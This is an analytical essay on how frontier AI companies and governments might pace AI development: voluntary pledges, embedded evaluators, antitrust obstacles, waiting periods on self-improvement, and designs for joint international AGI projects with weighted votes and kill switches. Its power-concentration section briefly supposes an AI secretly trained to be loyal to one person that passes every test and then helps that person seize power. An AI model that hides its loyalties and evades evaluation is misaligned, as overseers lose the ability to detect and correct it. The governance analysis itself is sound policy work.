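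The company may still have cared about safety after the change, since nine months later it delayed its next model even though its rivals were close. But outsiders can rely much less on a company's restraint when the company can rewrite the rule that requires it. No one else had signed either promise, so no one else could insist that the company keep it.

Amodei thinks good conduct can spread without an agreement. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested once a few recruits have done this. This seems like a plausible way to spread practices that take little effort, such as publishing risk reports. It is less likely to persuade a company to give up months of progress, since many good researchers want to work wherever the most capable models are.

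### The attempt of 2026

By the summer of 2026, some people inside the industry wanted more than individual promises. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the United States government to support tools for pacing AI. That month Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before their release. Neither the letter nor the proposal bound any company.

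Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. He said that pacing meant giving developers enough time to align their models and outsiders enough time to confirm it, not halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. But the only step Anthropic committed to by itself was to admit outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this lets others check what Anthropic does, but that slowing down still depended on other companies and governments.

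Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company SpaceXAI (also called xAI), endorsed the essay. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Amodei mainly fears AI that improves AI inside the companies, and withholding a model from customers would not slow that. A pact therefore has to specify whether it limits training, internal use or release.

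The essay also gave momentum to talks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun about a standards body. Hassabis had suggested copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves, with most of the money coming from the industry. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies first wanted federal supervision but later planned a body of their own. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

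The body would mainly set benchmarks for promises that the three companies had already made in public, though it might also test models itself. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that people in the industry thought the government's testing centre lacked the expertise and money for this work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination and wanted each company to take responsibility for its own products. FINRA is stronger than the planned body in that American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a government agency oversees it.

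Zuckerberg did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), and none of its four measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. The text does raise the possibility of legislation, stating that it "may make sense to codify these steps" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and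 Industry Leaders*).

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which announced Anthropic's delay and set out principles for a law. OpenAI's proposal followed a few hours later. It would define thresholds of ability using perplexity and other tests. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the model. OpenAI complained that it was making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers met comparable standards.

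| Step in 2026 | Who made a commitment | What they agreed to do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody | Nothing; it asked for government support | Nobody |
| Amodei's first essay, 12 September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Admit embedded evaluators | The evaluators |
| Planned standards body, September | Nobody until it exists | Meet benchmarks for their existing promises | The body, which the companies would largely fund |
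| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies, voluntarily | Keep internal controls and have someone audit them | Each company's own auditor and directors |
| Amodei's second essay, 30 November | Anthropic, voluntarily | Delay one model and try out a waiting period | Anthropic, with its evaluators watching |
| OpenAI's proposal, 30 November | Nobody | Nothing yet; it proposed thresholds and limits | OpenAI didn't say |

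By early December, the companies had agreed to let outsiders look at some of their work, but no company had promised another that it would slow down.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for long periods, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic's first embedded evaluators were six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They have offices, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

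Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers work on narrow questions and need its approval to publish. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Mowshowitz thinks evaluators have not received all of the employee-like access originally promised, though he still thinks it's good that the companies let them in.

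The restriction on model design could matter for an agreement about the pace of development. A company that found a much more efficient design could obey a limit on computing power and still advance quickly. Evaluators might see the results when they tested the finished model, but would find it harder to warn anyone beforehand.

The companies also choose their evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions METR's independence, saying that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Financial auditing has had this problem for longer. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from it, and in 2002 Congress created a public board to inspect auditors. A pact between AI companies could let the other members, or a regulator, appoint each company's evaluators.

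### What it cost to stop alone

Several developers slowed down in 2026 without an agreement. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It also paused work on its next-generation Astra model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI hasn't estimated how far its September pause set it back against competitors.

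Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks very substantial, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. The real loss is probably less, since research is continuing on a smaller scale. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

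These pauses show that companies can resist the incentive to race, but not that they would make longer pauses alone. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September is at least eight times as long as Anthropic's delay. Shareholders may also become less patient. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its directors can weigh its mission against profit because it is a public benefit corporation, but Holland & Knight still list directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks of a pacing agreement.

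### A speed limit that someone could check

Amodei proposes that a developer that finishes a much more capable model should have to wait before using it to improve the next one. He compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days and lets a government agency extend the wait.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast companies develop new models. If a new generation takes 90 days to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 16%, and a 90-day wait doubles it. If AI could build its successor almost instantly, the waiting period alone would determine the pace. A company could produce at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. The rule therefore slows companies only a little while progress is slow, and restrains them most in the situation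 that Amodei fears.

The New Indian Express objects that nobody outside a company can measure how fast its AI is improving itself. Amodei had compared a limit on that speed to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, but satellites could count missile launchers, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one where it is answering users' questions. The newspaper thinks a better comparison is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance.

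A waiting period is easier to check from inside the company. Evaluators could note when training finished and search the company's records for the model's first use in research on its successor. But a company could divide a large improvement into several small ones, none of which triggered the wait. It could also label its work as safety research, which Anthropic's trial exempts. And older models could keep working on the successor during the wait. The rule would need a capability test to decide when the wait applies, and someone other than the developer to run it.

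### When slowing down together breaks the law

American courts generally won't enforce an illegal contract, so companies can't make a pact binding unless it is lawful. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down by itself for any reason, though restraint is hardest to sustain alone. If competitors agree to slow down together, a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output or hold back innovation.

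Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, and want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' public statements, and cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It presents Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' endorsements as the acceptance.

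Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent. The companies could answer that publicly supporting an idea isn't agreeing to act on it, and that Lehane's remark might describe only talks about standards. A company that reads this complaint may well say less about coordination, which would make a pact harder for the public to scrutinise.

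The complaint doesn't claim that the safety fears are fake, and it may not need to. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would argue that their case is different because they would be limiting a hazard, not protecting their fees, but they can't count on good intentions as a defense.

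Officials have been sceptical of an exemption but willing to talk. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the same division, argued that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety and that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. A legal analysis published by Mondaq collects these remarks and explains which kinds of cooperation are probably lawful.

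Companies face fairly little antitrust risk when they share technical information about dangers, such as a flaw in a model, an attempt at misuse, an incident or a defence that worked. The FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that sharing similar information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. The risk grows when companies discuss how capable their next models will be, how much they will spend on training, when they will release something or how fast they should go. Companies would need to share this information to make an agreement on pace. Evaluators who work at several companies could also create a risk if they carried one company's plans to another.

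Kanter's argument is convincing for ordinary defects, because a company can fix its own product whatever its rivals do. It doesn't apply to the problem in the payoff table, where the danger comes from the speed of the race, which no company can reduce alone.

The companies have several possible ways to make cooperation lawful:

- The Justice Department can review a proposed collaboration and say whether it intends to challenge it. This gives some comfort, but it doesn't stop consumers or state governments from suing.
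- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can reduce the damages for joint research that companies disclose to the government. Holland & Knight say that existing protections of this kind are only partial.
- The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence for some agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. Officials used it for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but it is unclear whether it would cover a slowdown in AI.
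- Congress can pass an exemption. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies.
- The government can set the limit itself. Companies that obey it don't need an agreement with each other, and they are generally free to lobby for it together.

Even a modest legal risk can undo an agreement that the companies want. In the version of the game where racing alone is worth 7 points and slowing down together is worth 8, a company that expects to lose more than one point to lawsuits over the agreement would do better to stay out.

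A merger would raise a different legal problem. Once companies merge, their internal decisions no longer count as agreements between competitors. But the government can sue to block a merger that may substantially reduce competition, and a merger of the leading AI developers would be an obvious target. A consortium wouldn't necessarily escape the Sherman Act. In 2010 the Supreme Court decided that American football teams were still separate businesses when they licensed their logos through a company they jointly owned. Proposals for a joint project between companies should therefore include a legal plan, and probably a proposed law.

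### The charge that safety is cover for a cartel

Some critics think the legal obstacle is a good thing. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a cartel under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as saying the dispute is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that govern it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and want safety talks structured differently.

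Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) gives the economic argument. Anthropic lets evaluators in voluntarily and then asks governments to make its competitors do the same. A rule that costs every company the same amount hurts small ones most, so a large company can gain from it even though it also pays. For example, a compliance cost of $50 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million.

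Companies have used standards bodies to exclude competitors before. In the 1980s American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its standards. The Supreme Court let a plastic manufacturer's antitrust case against one of the steel companies stand. The body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could similarly exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, by writing tests that only a company with full control of its model can pass.

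But a rule can help incumbents and still be necessary. Safety regulations may benefit existing airlines by making it expensive to start a new one, and passengers are still right to want them. It is better to judge a proposal by its terms than by its sponsors' motives. Amodei's principles apply to companies with models at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt until they came close to catching up. According to Mynavi News, he also wants to let American states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they obeyed the regulations. A company that wanted only a cartel would probably ask for the opposite. However, the planned standards body began with three of the largest developers and no government oversight, which is close to what Gomez objects to.

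An assessor could ask the sponsors to accept terms that would be inconvenient for a cartel. The sponsors could give smaller companies and outside researchers seats on the standards body, pay most of the testing costs, publish the evidence for each limit, and let the exemption expire unless Congress renews it. The exemption could also forbid any discussion of prices, customers or wages.

### What a law would add

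The companies' best answer to the critics is that only a law can bind everyone. In September Amodei called regulation the most effective method of pacing because it would cover companies unwilling to cooperate. Meta, for example, has refused to coordinate, and a company that stays out of a voluntary pact can gain from everyone else's restraint. Amodei wrote in his second essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. American law still couldn't bind developers in China.

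Amodei's five principles would require companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and to publicly report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check the companies' practices. The waiting period would restrain self-improvement, and models above certain levels of ability would have to meet matching safety and security standards. The authorities could block training and internal use as well as public release.

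Whether such a law would work depends on its enforcement. Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that risk reports and audits would do much to constrain a company that wanted to game them. He complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and kept another as its real policy. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax within days of the first essay, so a law might also depend on officials who don't believe in the danger.

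Fines alone would have to be enormous to deter cheating. If a company expects to gain $20 billion by reaching the next generation of models a few months early, and regulators have an 80% chance of catching it, the fine must be more than $25 billion. If the chance is 50%, the fine must be more than $40 billion. A company that expected to win control of superintelligence might ignore any fine, because it would expect to be too powerful to punish by the time the case reached a court. The power to stop a training run in progress is much more useful, because it prevents the company from gaining by cheating.

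## Choose the members, the owners and the scope

Laws and pacts leave each company in charge of what it builds, but the founders of a merger have to decide who may join, who owns the weights, how the members vote and what they may build. These choices affect safety because they determine who could misuse the result and which outsiders still have a reason to race.

### The main designs

In the chapter on collaboration in his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that a broad collaboration gives many people a say in a project's aims but doesn't need many people to do the work, though he didn't design an organisation. For example, all of humanity, perhaps through the United Nations, could sponsor a project that employed a single scientist. He thought a project shared by large countries would need much tighter security than CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and that its scientists might have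 to live in isolation until they finished. He also suggested that companies promise in advance to share with everyone any profits above some enormous level, such as a trillion dollars a year.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single, highly secure facility that would be the only place where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. Although they called it a consortium, it would be a merger. Its member states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere else, the same limit as in the MIRI draft. The facility's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Any country could join the ban and share the benefits, but only vetted researchers would do the most advanced work. The proposal has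 no voting rule, so it is unclear who would decide whether a proof was good enough. A later version, in *Taking control* (2023), also makes MAGIC responsible for preventing illegal development elsewhere. MAGIC would have the expertise for this, but it would have a conflict of interest because the ban it enforced would also protect its monopoly.

Miles Brundage, who had earlier been wary of a secretive international effort, has since proposed an open one. *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a “CERN for AI”* describes a civilian project that starts with a few companies and countries and gradually grows. The members would first build chips and data centres secure enough to protect the weights from the most capable thieves. They would then agree on a safety plan before building AI far beyond human level and distributing smaller versions of it around the world. Brundage puts security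 first because thieves would probably steal anything the members pooled without it. He leaves the membership, voting and commercial terms open, and thinks the lack of a detailed plan is the biggest obstacle to support.

The name "CERN for AI" is also used for much more modest proposals. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European institute that would give researchers ample resources to build trustworthy AI and would strengthen Europe's technology industry. Such an institute could become another competitor without replacing any existing one.

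*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes an arrangement close to the current one. One or more ordinary companies would build AGI, people and governments around the world would buy shares, and the host government would regulate the companies. Bostrom doesn't take a side on whether there should be one company or several. If there were only one, the government could help it buy its competitors and agree not to enforce antitrust law against it. Rival countries could buy shares too, up to perhaps 20% each, which might make them less eager to race or to sabotage the company.

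Forethought would create an organisation owned mainly by governments, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. These are the main differences between the four designs:

| Design | Members | Owner | Voting | What it builds | Who benefits | What outsiders may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any country that joins the ban | Open; member states support it together | Open | Provably safe models, scientific tools, then more general AI | Member states | Build narrow AI, but nothing above 10²⁴ FLOP |
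| Brundage's CERN for AI | Companies and countries, a few at first | Open | Open | AI far beyond human level, after work on security and safety | Everyone, through smaller versions | Open; the project aims to be far ahead of them |
| Bostrom's open investment | Anyone who buys shares | Shareholders | By shares, perhaps of several classes | AGI and products that use it | Shareholders, customers, and governments through taxes | Compete, unless governments forbid it |
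| Forethought's plan | Nine founding countries and later investors | Investors, mostly governments | By equity, but only countries vote | AGI, then superintelligence | Investors and countries that keep the rules | Train models up to 10²⁷ FLOP |

The two limits on outsiders differ by a factor of 1,000. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three hours but would need about four months to reach 10²⁷. Forethought's higher limit would therefore be much easier to enforce, but it would let outsiders get much closer to the frontier.

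### Why a coalition of democracies

Under Forethought's proposal, the founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries could buy equity later. Companies and individuals could too, but they wouldn't get votes. The proposal leaves out China because Forethought assumes the United States would refuse to include China, and leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later.

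Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the possibility that the board of the first AGI project ends up running the world. Avoiding a dictatorship would then matter most. If several governments shared control, each would fear the others enough to insist on checks. A coalition of democracies would also be safer than one democracy, because would-be autocrats are less likely to lead most of nine countries than to lead any particular one.

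The note gives three reasons not to include every country. First, the United States probably wouldn't give up that much power. Second, support for authoritarian rule is lower in the countries most likely to join. There, 31% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 64% across the 24 countries surveyed. Third, most of the gain in diversity comes from avoiding a dictator. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a 100-million-fold increase, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion is only about a tenfold increase.

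The third argument is weak because it treats the step from one person to ten as equal to the step from 800 million to eight billion. The nine founders have about 9% of the world's population but would own 67% of the project. Forethought admits that this is unfair but defends it as perhaps the best arrangement the United States would accept.

It is also unclear why the United States would accept even this. Partners could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold equipment, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced circuits, or to sell it to China. Forethought concedes such threats are unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed superintelligence was close. The United States also wouldn't have to give up much under the voting rules.

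### Who can block a decision

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that follow the rules would share another 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights, restricting its goals or changing the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes and, in Forethought's summary of the plan, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The other eight founders could supply them, with a third of a point to spare. The non-founders together would have 33%, which isn't quite enough to block a decision that every founder supports.

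The founders' rule gives small countries more power. Six of the nine founders have to agree to a major decision, so the United States needs five partners, and any four founders can block it. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could block a decision together, and so could the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

However, Forethought's draft treaty leaves this rule out and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States could then gain control of major decisions if private investors bought enough of the shares, because those shares would lose their votes. The following table assumes that shares without votes don't count towards the total:

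| Who holds the shares | United States' share of the votes | Extra votes it needs for a major decision |
|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of them | 52% | 14.7 points |
| Private investors buy half of the 23% | 58.8% | 7.9 points |
| Private investors buy all of the 23% | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders have received shares so far | 77.6% | None |

In the last two cases, the United States could rewrite the treaty by itself. Restoring the founders' rule would prevent this, as would requiring the largest member to win a fixed share of everyone else's votes, no matter how the equity changed hands.

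The United States could still veto any attempt to enforce the treaty against it. Training runs also aren't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could start one with its own votes, as long as it kept to a safety policy that had passed with two-thirds of the votes. Partners worried about this should ask to add training runs to the list.

The plan backs up these votes with physical checks. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests a milder version in case the United States refuses. Each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. If the other eight founders owned half the chips and destroyed them all, the United States could carry on with the rest.

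Each founder would also hold a piece of the encrypted weights, and it would take six founders to unlock the model. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing. A computer draws a curve that crosses the vertical axis at a point representing the key, and gives each founder a different point on the curve. Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. If the curve takes six points to determine, any six founders can work out the key, but five learn nothing about it. This protects the stored weights well, but somebody has to unlock them to run the model, and whoever controls the computers might then be able to copy them.

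### An agreement with an end date

Forethought's arrangement would end five years after the arrival of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. The members would then negotiate a permanent one. Designing in advance a good government for a world with superintelligence would be very hard, and people might do it better with advanced AI's help.

The votes would stay fixed until then. If votes depended on population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens or by using robots to raise enormous numbers of children. One vote per country would be very unequal, because a person in any of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much influence as an American. Fixed votes would avoid both problems, but they would become less fair as populations changed.

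An interim agreement is risky because the strongest member may not want to replace it. Intelsat's founders made a similar bargain in 1964, when the United States accepted that it would have less influence later because everyone expected its lead in technology to shrink. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to accept this if its lead in AI were growing. A member that had controlled a superintelligence for five years might be too powerful to bargain with. The treaty could reduce this risk by specifying what happens if negotiations over a replacement fail, such as a cut in the largest member's vote to 40%.

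### What outsiders would receive

Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they didn't train models above the limit without permission. They could buy cheap, restricted access to the project's models and trade in products made with AI. They would also share 10% of the equity, half divided equally and half by population. The members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. A country that broke the rules would lose all of this.

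If every country in the world qualified, India would receive about 0.9% of the equity, and a country of a million people about 0.03%. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment, so no country would get one from its reserved share alone. These shares could still be worth a lot of money if the project transformed the world economy.

The promise about sovereignty is less convincing. A project with superintelligence might be able to disarm every army in the world, and outsiders could not punish it for breaking the promise. They would have to rely on the founders to restrain one another.

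China would probably find these terms hard to accept. Even if it bought all of the 23% for sale, it couldn't block a major decision on its own. It would have to give up its own frontier training in exchange for money and a minority vote. The Soviet Union refused a similar offer in 1946 from the United States, which was then ahead in nuclear weapons. The MAGIC proposal suggests instead that the United States and China could lead the project together. That would do more to end the race, but the two governments would have to trust each other with the most dangerous research.

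### What CERN, ITER and Intelsat achieved

The people who design AI projects often borrow from international projects of the past. These three are among the most popular models:

| | CERN | ITER | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the members built | Particle accelerators, including the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) | A fusion reactor in France, still unfinished | The first global network of communications satellites |
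| How they governed it | 25 member states with one vote each; richer members pay more | Seven members, including China, Russia and the United States; the most important decisions need unanimity | Votes weighted by use, with 60.1% for the United States at first |
| Cost | The LHC accelerator had a budget of 2.6 billion Swiss francs, and a 2001 review found an overrun of about 480 million | About €5 billion by the 2006 estimate, now more than €20 billion | The American company that managed it raised $200 million, about $2 billion in today's money |
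| Timing | The LHC was due in 2005, started in 2008, and broke down for more than a year after nine days | Due to start in 2016, now expected in 2034 | First satellite in 1965, eight months after the agreement; global coverage in 1969 |

These records show that joint projects aren't always slow. ITER has been delayed partly because its members contribute mostly parts instead of money, so that each country's industry gains experience. The parts then have to fit together. In 2022 ITER announced that some sections of the reactor's vessel had misshapen edges and cooling pipes had cracked, and the repairs took years. Intelsat also tried to give members contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. The members of an AI project would do better to copy Intelsat and choose the best people for each job, wherever they come from.

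Intelsat had a head start, though, because COMSAT, the company that managed it, had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. The interim agreement took only about two years to negotiate, but the permanent one didn't take effect until four years after talks on it began. A joint AI project could start as quickly if it hired an existing company, but that company would know far more about the technology than the governments overseeing it.

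Intelsat's voting rule might also work for AI. The most important decisions required the United States plus 12.5 voting points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so at least one European country had to agree. If members hadn't agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5 points from others, so Europe couldn't block the decision forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. The permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40%.

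The way these projects share knowledge is much harder to copy. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and rules out military work. Intelsat gave its members free access to inventions and technical data, and ITER's members share what they learn. An AI project that did the same would help outsiders catch up. Military uses will also matter much more for AI than they did for civilian satellites.

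Another difference is that none of the three needed to stop the rest of the world from competing. Anyone with enough money could build an accelerator or a fusion reactor. The Soviet Union set up a rival satellite network in 1971, and Intelsat later competed with national and regional systems. These rivals took some of Intelsat's customers, but a rival superintelligence project could destroy the world. An AI project would therefore need far stronger powers over outsiders.

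Under a reliable ban, an AI project could accept even an 18-year delay like ITER's, as long as its members spent the time on safety and not on fixing parts that don't fit. Intelsat is the only one of the three that earned a return for its investors. Profit would help keep an AI project's members together, but it would also give them a reason to sell a model before they understood it.

### How a sole project concentrates power

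The most serious objection to a single project is that it would give too much power to whoever controls it. In a 2024 note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson describe several ways this could happen if Western developers merged.

A merger would remove the competitors that now scrutinise each other's models, so there might be nobody outside the project who could expose abuse.

The rest of the world would probably also get weaker AI. A company with competitors has to sell its best models quickly and cheaply or lose its customers. A monopoly could keep its best models for itself, which would widen the gap between what its leaders and everyone else could do.

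A single project would also become closer to the government, because the president can pay much more attention to one project than to five. The project would gain the government's resources, and neither would be independent enough to restrain the other.

Finally, somebody inside the project could train an AI to be secretly loyal to them. It might behave normally in every test and then help that person seize power. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect this. If the army, the courts and most businesses used the same model, a single hidden loyalty could compromise them all.

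The note also suggests some safeguards. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. The project could publish its capabilities and risk assessments, and the law could restrict how much money it makes or forbid it to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media. But a powerful enough project could ignore these rules, just as it could ignore a monopoly's other internal checks.

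An international project could be better at detecting secret loyalties than the American one that Hadshar and Davidson mostly had in mind. Eight partner governments would have strong reasons to check whether the AI was secretly loyal to the American president. To find out, they would need their own experts, full access to the training data, and separate AI systems. A vote on the board wouldn't be enough, because they couldn't object to a secret loyalty they didn't know about.

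Forethought and Bostrom disagree about whether private companies are safer. Forethought says that nobody designed corporate boards to govern political power, and that a chief executive with AGI could stop obeying the board. Bostrom trusts property law because it is old and well tested. He expects wealthy investors to resist a government that tries to seize the company, and the government to regulate the company. He also points out that a project owned by the American government would exclude 95.8% of the world's population.

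But wide ownership doesn't guarantee wide control. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000. A founder who owned 0.1% of the company, all in special shares, would have slightly more than half the votes if everyone else owned ordinary shares. The numbers are only illustrative, and Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely too. His model also protects the company from the government better than it protects the world from the company, since both protections depend on courts that can still make the owner of an AGI obey.

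The strength of the objection depends on what would happen without a merger. If one developer would soon pull far ahead of the others, power would become concentrated anyway, perhaps in the hands of somebody who had agreed to no checks. If several developers would stay close, merging them would remove a valuable protection. The person who wrote Forethought's plan has become more hesitant about it for a related reason. He now thinks it more likely that AI's improvement of itself will be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

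### Give the project less to do

A project could prevent a race without controlling everything. It could do only the largest training runs and let companies compete to turn the resulting models into products. Similarly, Intelsat owned satellites, while its members owned and operated the ground stations that communicated with them.

This would preserve much of the competition that customers care about, and companies would have more reason to support the project if it left them a profitable business. To be safe, the project would have to keep the weights on its own computers and let companies adapt the models remotely. Even then, a company could accidentally or deliberately train away a model's safeguards, so the project would have to test each adapted version before anyone sold it. It should also offer every company the same models on the same day at the same price, so that it couldn't use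 access to reward its friends or ruin its critics.

A different way to narrow the project is to restrict what its AI can do. Another note in Forethought's series argues that an international project should limit only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research, while promoting helpful ones such as forecasting and ethical reasoning. People would then get better advice about how to handle superintelligence before AI could build it for them. Countries that could still use AI for medicine and most of their industry would also have less reason to race. Under Forethought's draft treaty, member countries could likewise get permission for a very large training run of their own if they let the project check that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate much AI research.

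Governments have steered a technology this way before. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T planned a satellite system that would mostly have served rich countries, because calls between them were the most profitable. Through Intelsat, the American government secured a system of satellites that stayed above a fixed point on the Earth and worked with ground stations cheap enough for poorer countries to afford.

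But separating the abilities of a general AI is harder than choosing an orbit. AI research is largely programming, mathematics and planning experiments, and a model that was bad at all three would be much less useful for science and business. Developers could remove papers about AI from the training data, but a capable model might work out what was missing, or somebody could teach it later. Forethought isn't sure that the separation is technically possible. An assessor could ask the sponsors to demonstrate it with current models. They would build a model that is excellent at forecasting but can't improve a training program, then pay outsiders to try to restore the missing ability.

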